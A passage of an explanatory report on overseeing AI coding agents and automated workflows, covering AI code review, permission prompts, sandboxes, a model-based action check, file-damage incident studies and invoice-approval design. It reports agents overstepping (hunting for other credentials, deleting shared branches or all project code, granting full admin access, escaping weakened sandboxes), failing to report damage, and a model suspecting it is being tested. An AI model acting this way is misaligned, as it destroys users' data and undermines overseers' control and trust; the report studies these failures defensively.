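Most developers said that AI had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews. The speed figure may be unreliable, because developers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI was speeding them up. Developers who used AI for review also reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

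Developers' most common complaint was that AI reviewers missed important issues. Some 54% said this happened at least half the time, and 35% said the comments were inaccurate that often. Wrong comments waste time because someone has to work out that they are wrong. One developer switched off automatic posting after colleagues complained and now runs the AI reviewer privately, passing on only the useful comments.

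The same agent often writes and reviews the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% of whom said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey. Self-review can catch slips, as it did with many of the security flaws in Sun and colleagues' tests. But an agent that has misunderstood "amount owed" will probably repeat the mistake in its review, as it does in its tests.

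As with tests, a new session or a different model is likely to be more independent. But different models can share blind spots. All six in Wu and colleagues' security tests failed on more than half of the tasks. Those tests measured writing code, not reviewing it, and models may be better at finding flaws than at avoiding them.

The instructions also matter. Developers in the survey rated repeated passes and using several agents as especially helpful, followed by project-specific instructions. A request to "review this change" tends to produce the same generic checking that failed in the experiment. "For each requirement, find an input on which this code gives the wrong answer, and run it" would be better, because the reviewer can then see the failure.

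### Whether people still need to review code

Some companies have stopped requiring people to read code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction to agents at the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Supporters argue that human review delays work that agents could finish, and that people aren't very good at reviewing code. The silent-defect experiment gives the second argument some support, since even the advanced programmers missed or failed to fix more than 40% of the defects.

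They can also point to the company that He and colleagues studied, where the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise when people reviewed a smaller share of the changes. If human review had been catching many serious faults, one might expect reversals to have increased sharply as review declined.

However, developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem. An overpayment to suppliers could continue for months before anyone traced it to the code, and developers repair some faults later instead of reversing the change. He and his colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower damage. Review also has benefits that reversals don't measure, such as keeping people familiar with a system they may have to repair.

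Tests alone can't replace reviewers, because the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many changes that passed the tests. Guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and the Debian project, which maintains a widely used operating system, still require a person to review every change.

A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues offered a more persuasive argument for not reading code, suggesting that people could treat it as a black box if the tests captured exactly what the users wanted. People would then have to review the tests and take full responsibility for them. This would move human review from the code to the requirements, where knowledge of the business matters most. The approach suits calculations with exact answers better than security, where a flaw may lie in something that nobody thought to test.

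In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of reviewers said they now concentrate more on higher-level matters such as design and purpose. A reviewer who looks only at these could easily miss the condition that skips refunds, because it is a single line in a routine that looks sensible. They could still catch the mistake without reading code by asking to see a test that includes a refund.

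## Authorising an agent's actions while it works

Code review happens after an agent has written a change, and by then the agent may already have done damage. While fixing the refund routine, a coding agent might install software, delete files or send data to another service. These actions take effect immediately, and rejecting the pull request doesn't reverse them.

Suppose the agent runs out of disk space during its tests and requests a command that deletes a folder called "invoices_old". Any control has to apply before the harness runs the command. Four kinds of control are common, and many products combine them.

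| Arrangement | How it handles the deletion | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The agent waits until a person approves the command | Interruptions, and people who stop reading the prompts |
| Fixed permission rules | A rule allows or blocks every command of that form | Someone has to foresee what the agent will need |
| Sandbox | The deletion works only if the folder is inside the area the agent can change | Setup time, and some legitimate work fails |
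| Automatic check | Another model compares the command with the user's request, then allows or blocks it | Missed dangers, harmless actions blocked, extra computing |

### Why agents overstep

An agent can exceed its authority without ill intent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agent. In some, the agent understood the goal but took more initiative than the user would have approved. One agent hit a login error and started searching for other credentials instead of asking for help. Such persistence is useful when a test fails, but the user had not authorised this search.

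Other incidents happened because the agent misjudged what an action would affect. A user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computer cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been someone else's. The agent with the full disk could make a similar mistake by treating "invoices_old" as leftovers when the folder holds the only scans of last year's invoices.

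Vague requests make both kinds of mistake more likely. When a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest described security flaws. The researchers looked for causes in the model, the harness and the user's review, and often found more than one cause for the same report.

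| Where the cause lay | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | The agent deletes files that the user asked it to archive |
| Harness | 218 | The safeguards allow a command without regard to what it will do |
| User's review | 105 | The user has turned off permission prompts |

In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it went too far in pursuing the right one. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

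Written instructions did not reliably prevent this. The model ignored an instruction in 38 reports. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction from the prompt when it shortened a long conversation, as Codex does. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its prompt.

Among the reports that show whether the user could recover the files, 40% describe permanent loss of some or all of the data, and another 29% describe a recovery that took substantial effort. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so users can't rely on it to report the damage.

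The 290 reports help show how agents damage files, but they can't show how often this happens. People are more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a session where nothing went wrong, and nobody knows how many sessions the reports were drawn from.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Permission prompts work only if people read them and recognise a dangerous request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how people respond to a harmful request, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers.

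The testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did not run the command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses another model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

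The check allowed only six of the commands that the testers refused, so asking these testers to approve every action as well would have added very little. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which repeated requests lead people to approve without looking closely. Fatigue explains only some of the misses, because testers missed more than four-fifths of the commands even early in a session. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but might not be enough.

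Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in an article announcing that the check would become the default. The testers were working outside their own projects and had no files of their own to lose, whereas a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of work. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the check may have detected them more easily than it would ordinary cases of an agent doing more than it was asked.

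Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The users were doing their own work, but they may have chosen different approval settings for different kinds of task, so the automatic check may not account for the whole difference.

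Users' accounts fit the experiment fairly well. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

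The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may have overstated how carefully they read. Of these respondents, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Most also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrative control of the machine (56.1%).

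Users also seem to respond differently depending on what they are asked to approve. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in terms the user can compare with what they wanted, and it arrives before the agent has done much. Users may reject a plan only because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. It does suggest that people who routinely approve individual commands are still willing to disagree with an agent.

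A command, by contrast, may show little about its effects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues linked 31 reports to uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine and doesn't show what the script contains. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether and how the user can undo the action. For the deletion, "This permanently removes 4,200 scanned invoices, and there is no backup" would be much more informative than the command.

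### Fixed permission rules

A permission rule settles a class of requests in advance. A developer might allow the agent to read any file in the project, block it from deleting anything, and require it to ask before doing anything else. The rules apply the same way every time, and the developer can read them before the agent starts.

Many people write rules mainly to stop the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule by June 2026 that allowed some shell commands (text commands to the operating system) to run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

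Permission rules that match the form of a command also can't express many of the conditions that careful users care about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that people write for Claude Code with the controls built into it. Using an automatic classifier, it estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the instructions, though its hand-labelled sample suggests that the true share is lower. For example, enforcing "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which the permission rules don't inspect.

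*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) found that standing rules about consequences, such as "ask before spending money", blocked less overreach than either of two other methods. The 113 participants oversaw a simulated day of actions by a personal agent. Some approved every action themselves, others wrote four standing rules beforehand, and a third group had a model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to them.

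One reason is that participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the run. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. The model had correctly referred all seven of these actions to the participants who used it, along with three that the task required. A check that only refers doubtful actions to a person still depends on that person's answer.

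### Sandboxes and least privilege

A sandbox's limits apply to every command the agent runs. They are one way to apply the principle of least privilege, which is to give a person or program only the access its task requires. An agent fixing the refund routine needs to change the code, run the tests and read some sample documents, but it doesn't need access to the live accounts, suppliers' bank details or the rest of the developer's files.

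If the folder "invoices_old" is outside the sandbox, the agent can't delete it, even if the agent misjudges the folder's importance and nobody notices at the time. But the sandbox doesn't protect the folder if it is in the project, where the agent must be able to change files. Of the harmful cases that Zhong, Liao and colleagues examined, 42% involved damage or leaks outside the project, so a sandbox around the project folder would have left more than half of these cases possible.

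A tight sandbox can also stop legitimate work. The same researchers linked 41 reports to sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work, including some that blocked test suites or prevented programs from building. Products then offer to run the failed command without the sandbox, and users who see this offer repeatedly may turn the sandbox off.

When a sandbox does fit, it reduces prompts to the user. Zhong, Liao and colleagues gave several agents 112 simple file tasks and counted how often each had to stop for the user. Codex, which ran commands in a sandbox first, averaged 0.4 interruptions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code, 1.3 for GitHub Copilot and 2.2 for Google's Gemini. These were versions from early 2026, and other differences between the products could explain some of the gap.

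The researchers also built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can restore the earlier versions. The researchers tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage by itself in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them.

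This lets people judge what a command did instead of guessing what it will do. It works for files because the system can hold back the changes. It can't undo reading a password or sending an email, and deleting records from a live database requires other safeguards. YoloFS therefore still asks the user for permission before the agent can access private information.

### An automatic check by another model

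Anthropic's auto mode automatically checks an agent's actions, concentrating on those that could do serious harm. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without this check. A second model reviews most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project. It sees the user's messages and the actions the agent has requested, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't.

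The second model checks whether the user authorised the specific action. An action isn't authorised just because it helps towards the user's goal. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting them in bulk. The model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the action again with more reasoning before giving a final answer.

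When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and involve a person. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The check caught this clear breach of the principle of least privilege.

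In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the check on two sets of real actions. The check missed about nine (17%) of the 52 actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, the user might have asked the agent to clean up a pull request without agreeing to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The agent makes the same mistake when it oversteps, so the check isn't fully independent of the agent.

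Anthropic called the check a substantial improvement on having no prompts but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Its August experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

### When dangerous actions are rare

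The value of a check depends on how many harmless actions it blocks for each dangerous one it catches. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 9,990 are harmless. The rates that Anthropic measured imply roughly these results:

| Who or what decides | Rates used | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approving every action | August | 1 | Not measured |
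| Automatic check | August for catches, March for harmless blocks | 9 | 40 |
| Automatic check | March | 8 | 40 |
| Its quick first decision alone | March | 9 | 849 |

The numbers are illustrative, because the rates come from different tests. The August catch rates are for planted commands, while the March figures are from an earlier version of the check, tested on real actions. Anthropic's staff may also use the agent differently from customers.

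The last two rows show that using only the quick first decision, which is more cautious, would catch about one more dangerous action but block about 800 more harmless ones. Many users would probably respond by turning the check off, so it would no longer catch any dangerous actions.

With the full check, roughly one in five blocked actions is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. A person who reviewed only blocked actions would have about 49 to consider instead of 10,000 and much more reason to take each seriously, which ought to improve attention. However, participants in the simulated day had only 18 actions to consider and still approved most of the overreach.

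Newer models overstep less often in tests. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). These scenarios give a model an unusual opportunity to overstep, so the percentages don't apply to everyday work. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

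If dangerous actions in the example became rarer by the same factor as between the two Mythos models, fewer than one action in 10,000 would be dangerous, but the check would still block about 40 harmless actions. Users would be safer, but nearly every block they saw would be a false alarm, and they might start overriding the check as readily as they now approve prompts.

### What an agent should do after a refusal

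A refusal can mean "don't use this command" or "don't do this at all". If a user refuses to let an agent delete "invoices_old" to free up space, the agent might clear its own temporary files instead, which the user would probably welcome. Or it might move the invoices elsewhere, which the user may also have wanted to prevent.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking but continued the task, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The researchers recommend that products let users choose between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

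When Anthropic's check blocks an action, the agent is instructed to look for a safer method without trying to get around the block. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The two approaches are compatible if the agent can tell a permitted alternative from a breach of the same limit. When it can't, Microsoft's rule favours stopping, so some tasks that the agent could have finished safely will be left undone.

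Microsoft had not yet used its draft code of conduct in training, but Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the company intends it to guide models from 2027. Agents in the file-damage reports sometimes ignored explicit instructions, which is a reason to enforce important limits outside the model too.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment with paid testers suggests that this review needs to differ from the usual stream of prompts. A company could let the agent work on the refund routine in a sandbox, with an automatic check on anything that reaches outside it, and ask a person only before the new routine goes live. The request could state which payments the change would affect, what the tests found and how to restore the old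 version.

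## Putting approval steps and error handling into a running workflow

Once live, the refund routine is part of a workflow that handles invoices every day. A model extracts the fields from each invoice. Nobody watches every run, so the workflow has to detect the model's mistakes automatically or send doubtful invoices to a person.

### How a step can succeed with a wrong value

A workflow platform normally marks a step as failed when something stops the step from finishing, for example when the model's provider doesn't respond. If the model returns an answer, the platform marks the step as successful, even if the answer is wrong.

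Making the model answer in a fixed format doesn't solve this. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a required answer format. GPT-5.4 followed the format 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the values exactly right. Exact matching is harsh, since "United States" counted as wrong where the benchmark expected "American". The researchers, who work for an AI vendor, also switched off the models' reasoning where they could. Most of the texts were encyclopedia articles, not invoices. Even so, a format check alone would have accepted most of the wrong values.

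Errors can also pass unnoticed from one step to the next. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a program identified each value in the model's answer by its line number, so when the model left out a line, every later value ended up in the wrong field. In another, error messages got into the notes that a model was summarising, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" that had never happened.

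These failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. People found about 70% of them by reading the output and noticing something wrong, while the system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing. Wu studied only failures that the tests had missed, so the results don't show that tests are useless. The study also covers only one system, which Wu owns.

### What public workflows contain

Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a model. They traced whether the model's output could reach an outside action, such as sending an email or changing a database record, and which steps came in between.

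| Between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow logic, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing that checks or controls the output | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A detected human approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path to an outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model step that the researchers could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

Workflow logic may not offer much protection. A condition that only chooses which Slack channel gets a message counts as logic, although it doesn't check whether the message is right. The figure for human approval could be too low, because the researchers looked for explicit approval steps and may have missed workflows that save a draft for someone to send. But a workflow counted as having human approval if even one of its paths included an approval step.

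Error handling was also uncommon. Of the 6,003 workflows, 1,829 used at least one of the platform's error-handling features, and in 684 of those the researchers could trace that handling to a model's output. The most common features were settings that control what happens after a step fails, retry the step, or pass on data even when the step produced none. None of these settings detects a wrong value from a step that succeeded, and some can let a workflow continue with a value missing.

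These are public templates, and many are probably examples or tutorials. They show how people design workflows to share, not how companies' private workflows behave. A company might add an approval step to a template before using it.

### Checks before anyone reviews the invoice

One of the two workflows Tang and colleagues studied closely is Han's *Automated invoice payment tracking with OCR, Claude AI, Slack & Notion DB*. Someone uploads an invoice or receipt to Slack, a text-recognition service reads it and a Claude model extracts the fields. Ordinary code then cleans up the model's output, looks for duplicates and searches the company's records for the same invoice. Depending on what it finds, the code might propose a new unpaid invoice or add a partial payment to an existing one. It sends currency mismatches, overpayments and ambiguous cases to a person.

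The model never changes the records directly, but the code bases its decisions on the fields the model extracted. Tang and colleagues point out that the checks mainly catch malformed, inconsistent or duplicate data and don't fully compare the values with the original invoice.

A workflow that pays suppliers needs a similar sequence with a few additions. It would start with a format check to confirm that every required field is present, the date is valid and the amount is a number. If the check fails, the workflow can ask the model once more, then send the invoice to a person if it fails again. It should not replace a missing tax amount with zero, because later steps would treat the zero as the actual amount.

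The next check compares the values with the document. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests searching the document for the extracted amount, preferably near a label such as "Total:". It also recommends checking that the lines add up to the subtotal and that the tax and total agree. If the text-recognition service misread a digit, the wrong amount will appear in both the extracted field and the recognised text, but the sums may reveal the error. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns that the supplier may have made the arithmetic mistake. The workflow should therefore send the invoice to a person instead of correcting the figure itself.

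The duplicate check looks for an earlier invoice with the same supplier and invoice number. A misread number can make an old invoice look new, so it helps to search by supplier, date and amount as well. The workflow then compares the invoice with the order and the warehouse receipt, which is called three-way matching. Matching can't replace the duplicate check, because a second copy of a correct invoice may also match the order. Invoices that fail any check or exceed a set amount go to a person.

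### Approval, rejection and silence

The other workflow Tang and colleagues studied is Sarvia's *Production AI Playbook*, a template in which a model improves a piece of writing and a reviewer approves or rejects it through Slack or email. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a manager.

When a reviewer approves an invoice, the workflow should make exactly the payment the reviewer saw. When a reviewer rejects one, the workflow should stop the payment and record the reason, because the next step depends on that reason. If the model misread the total, someone can correct it and run the checks again. If the supplier charged the wrong price, the purchasing department has to resolve it with the supplier.

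A workflow can easily mishandle an approval request that nobody answers. According to n8n's guide to human oversight, when the time limit on an approval step expires, the workflow continues without any approval data. The builder therefore has to add a check for a missing answer. If the next step checks only whether the reviewer rejected an invoice, the workflow will pay it even if the reviewer never answered.

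Other platforms handle unanswered approval requests differently. In Red Hat's *Configure nodes in workflow visualizer*, an expired request counts as denied. Kentico's web publishing software can move a page to the next step if nobody acts in time. For payments, it is safer to leave the invoice unpaid and alert a second approver early enough to avoid a late fee.

An approval can also become outdated. If a reviewer approves an invoice for $8,000 and the amount then changes to $8,100, the approval shouldn't cover the new amount. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each approval to the exact data the reviewer saw and the rules in force at the time. The step that carries out the action checks this record first and stops if anything has changed. Only that step holds the credentials for the action, so no other part of the workflow can bypass the approval.

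Their design also handles unclear replies from the outside system, such as the ambiguous "submitted" status that caused trouble for agents. If a payment request appears to fail, the workflow sends it again with the same unique key. A payment system that supports such keys detects the repeat and doesn't pay twice. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on records of past decisions, not in a live approval system.

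Reviewers also need to see the evidence. Lonkar recommends showing the extracted value next to the relevant part of the original image, along with the results of any checks. The Slack message in Han's template shows the amount already paid, the amount on the new receipt and the resulting total. A reviewer who looks only at these numbers can check the addition but can't tell whether the model misread the receipt.

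### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose 2% of the invoices that pass the automatic checks are still wrong, and each error costs the company $400 on average. Paying one of these invoices without review then has an expected loss of 0.02 × $400 = $8. If a review costs $3 and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, the review prevents an average loss of $8 × *d*. This is more than the review costs only if *d* is greater than 37.5%. After the cost of review, a reviewer who catches half the errors saves the company $1 per invoice, and one who catches a quarter loses it $1.

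More generally, review saves money if *d* > *c*/(*pL*), where *c* is the cost of a review, *p* is the share of invoices that are wrong and *L* is the cost of an error. Lonkar derives an equivalent rule from the chance that an invoice is still wrong after review, which has to be below 1.25% in this example. This rule also counts mistakes that reviewers make when they change correct values.

Larger invoices usually have more to lose. If an error costs 10% of the invoice amount and the other figures stay the same, the results are:

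| Invoice amount | Cost of an error | Expected loss without review | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50 | $1 | Review never pays |
| $1,500 | $150 | $3 | Review never pays (100% only breaks even) |
| $4,000 | $400 | $8 | 37.5% |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $20 | 15% |
| $45,000 | $4,500 | $90 | 3.3% |

The right threshold depends on what share of errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 39%, the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the code review experiment, review is worth its cost above about $3,850. If they catch 13.6%, as the testers who approved an agent's commands did, the threshold is about $11,000. Neither experiment involved invoices, so a company needs to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

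The threshold also depends on the error rate. If better automatic checks cut the rate from 2% to 0.5%, the expected loss on a $4,000 invoice falls to $2, and a $3 review isn't worth paying for even if it catches every error. But if 20% of the invoices that fail a check are wrong, the expected loss on a $500 invoice is $10, and the review is worth paying for if it catches more than 30% of the errors. So invoices that fail a check should be reviewed even when the amounts are small.

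Averages can hide rare, very expensive mistakes. A change to a supplier's bank details deserves review whatever the payment amount, because a fraudster could use it to divert every later one.

### Using the model's confidence

A workflow could also send an invoice to a person when the model reports low confidence, but a model's reported confidence can be unreliable. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that got about 26% of the fields wrong on a difficult set of invoices. Its reported confidence ranked a correct field above a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

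Kumar, who works for a financial software company, raised this to about 93% with a system that combined several kinds of evidence. The system had the model read the invoice in two different ways and compared the answers. It also measured how legible the relevant part of the page was. Of the fields the system was most confident about, 99.1% were correct. The test set had only 267 fields.

Once a company has a useful confidence score, it can set the cut-off for automatic approval using documents whose correct values it already knows. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a method that keeps the error rate among automatically approved fields below a chosen limit, with a stated level of statistical confidence. This works only if new documents resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

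*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a deployed system in which staff review every page but spend less effort on high-confidence ones. Of the 2,702 pages on which every field scored at least 0.99, only 19 were wrong. A lower cut-off, chosen to give 99% accuracy on one set of pages, gave 98.7% on another, so it is sensible to leave some margin when setting the cut-off.

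### Random audits

Invoices that pass every check and fall below the threshold are paid without anyone looking at them. To estimate how many are wrong, someone has to compare a random sample of them with the original documents. Checking only suspicious invoices would probably find more errors per hour but wouldn't give the overall error rate.

Combining a threshold with sampling is an old idea. *Payment Processing* (2003), from the US government's audit agency (GAO), describes federal rules that required staff to examine vouchers before paying them but allowed them to check only a statistical sample of vouchers up to $2,500.

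A workflow that makes no errors on a sample of invoices may still make them on others. Lonkar gives the formula for the highest error rate still plausible after *n* correct invoices, which at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 300 invoices, this is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 invoices without an error. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so 300 invoices from one supplier would be much weaker evidence than 300 from different suppliers.

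The audit also provides the error rate for the threshold calculation, but a small audit may not measure it precisely enough to settle the answer. If 10 of 500 invoices are wrong, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.6%. If an error costs $400 and a review costs $3, the catch rate needed could be anywhere from about 20% to about 70%.

### Planted errors

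A workflow's approval rate can be high because the reviewer is missing errors. The company n8n suggests that if a reviewer approves 99% of a workflow's outputs, the team can probably switch from reviewing each one to making occasional spot-checks. But if 2% of invoices are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error approves 98% of the invoices, and one who misses half the errors approves 99%.

A company can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. It might take a correct invoice, swap two digits in the extracted total and put it in the reviewer's queue. The workflow has to remove the planted invoice after the reviewer's decision so that the company never pays it.

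Airports already test baggage screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a system that adds images of guns or explosives to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted a fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require such systems, but that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. For the same reason, planted invoice errors should resemble the mistakes the model makes.

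People are also worse at finding things that are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises studies in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. If a company tests reviewers by planting many errors, they may catch a larger share than they would in normal work, and the measured catch rate would then be too high.

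Planting only a few errors makes the catch rate slow to measure. At one planted error per 50 invoices, a reviewer has to check 2,500 invoices to see 50 planted errors. If the reviewer catches 20 of those, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 28% and 54%. That range includes the 37.5% needed in the example, so the company still wouldn't know whether the reviews save more than they cost.

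### Alerts when the output changes

A workflow's error rate can change without any change to the workflow, for example when a large supplier redesigns its invoices. Audits may take weeks to reveal this. A team can get an earlier warning by counting how many invoices arrive each day, how many fail each check and how many are rejected by reviewers, and alerting someone when a count moves outside its usual range.

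If 2% of 1,000 weekly invoices normally fail the arithmetic check, an average week will have about 20 failures. Chance alone will rarely take the number above 33 or below 7, so those are reasonable limits for an alert. The lower limit matters because a check that has stopped working reports no failures. In the system Wu studied, 67 checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. Wu's remedy was to break something on purpose and confirm that the check detected it. In the invoice workflow, someone could regularly submit a test invoice that has a wrong total and payment disabled.

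Another model can check the output for problems, but it may recognise only familiar ones. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, built a monitor for the same assistant that combined fixed rules with a model. In offline tests, the rules caught all six examples of known failures and none of four new ones. Sixteen of 24 past incidents produced no faulty text for a monitor to read, in some cases because a job had never run. The monitor itself failed silently ten times during development.

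Wu therefore kept a weekly half-hour in which a person reads the assistant's output as a user would. For the invoice workflow, someone in accounts could use that time to compare a few paid invoices with the original documents and check whether any expected invoices are missing. Alerts also need a route that doesn't depend on the system they monitor. If the workflow sends both approval requests and alerts through Slack, a broken Slack connection will block the approvals and the alert about the failure.

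## Maintaining an automation as requirements and systems change

An alert can show that a workflow has gone wrong, but somebody then has to change it. Sometimes the cause is a new company rule, such as a lower threshold for procurement review. Other causes are external and often come without notice, such as when a supplier redesigns its invoices, an update to the accounting software renames a field, or the model's provider withdraws the version that extracts the amounts. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) cites older estimates that maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost.

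Maintaining an automation differs from building one because each change starts from the result of the last. For example, a duplicate currency converter makes every later change to currency handling harder. Programmers call this technical debt because a shortcut saves time at first but adds work to later changes, like interest on a loan, until somebody removes the shortcut.

Most tests of coding agents involve a single change to a project that people have maintained, so they can't measure how well an agent maintains an automation as requirements and systems change. Three benchmarks from 2026 instead require agents to build on their own earlier work.

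### The same task from two starting points

The main challenge in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was separating the effect of inherited code from the difficulty of the next task. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent makes each change in a new session, and hidden tests check the result. For the second and third changes, the agent does the task twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier changes and once from its own. Everything else is the same, so the average difference in success measures how much building on its own code lowers the agent's success.

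The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neither was a frontier model. In a September test by the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026), Luna scored 73% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 65%, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each scored 92%.

Across 1,996 pairs of runs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the difference was only 1.8 points, and in the opposite direction, on the first change, where both runs started from identical code.

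The loss grew to 14.0 points when success also required passing all tests from earlier changes. The table uses this stricter definition and groups the pairs by the state of the agent's own code before the new task.

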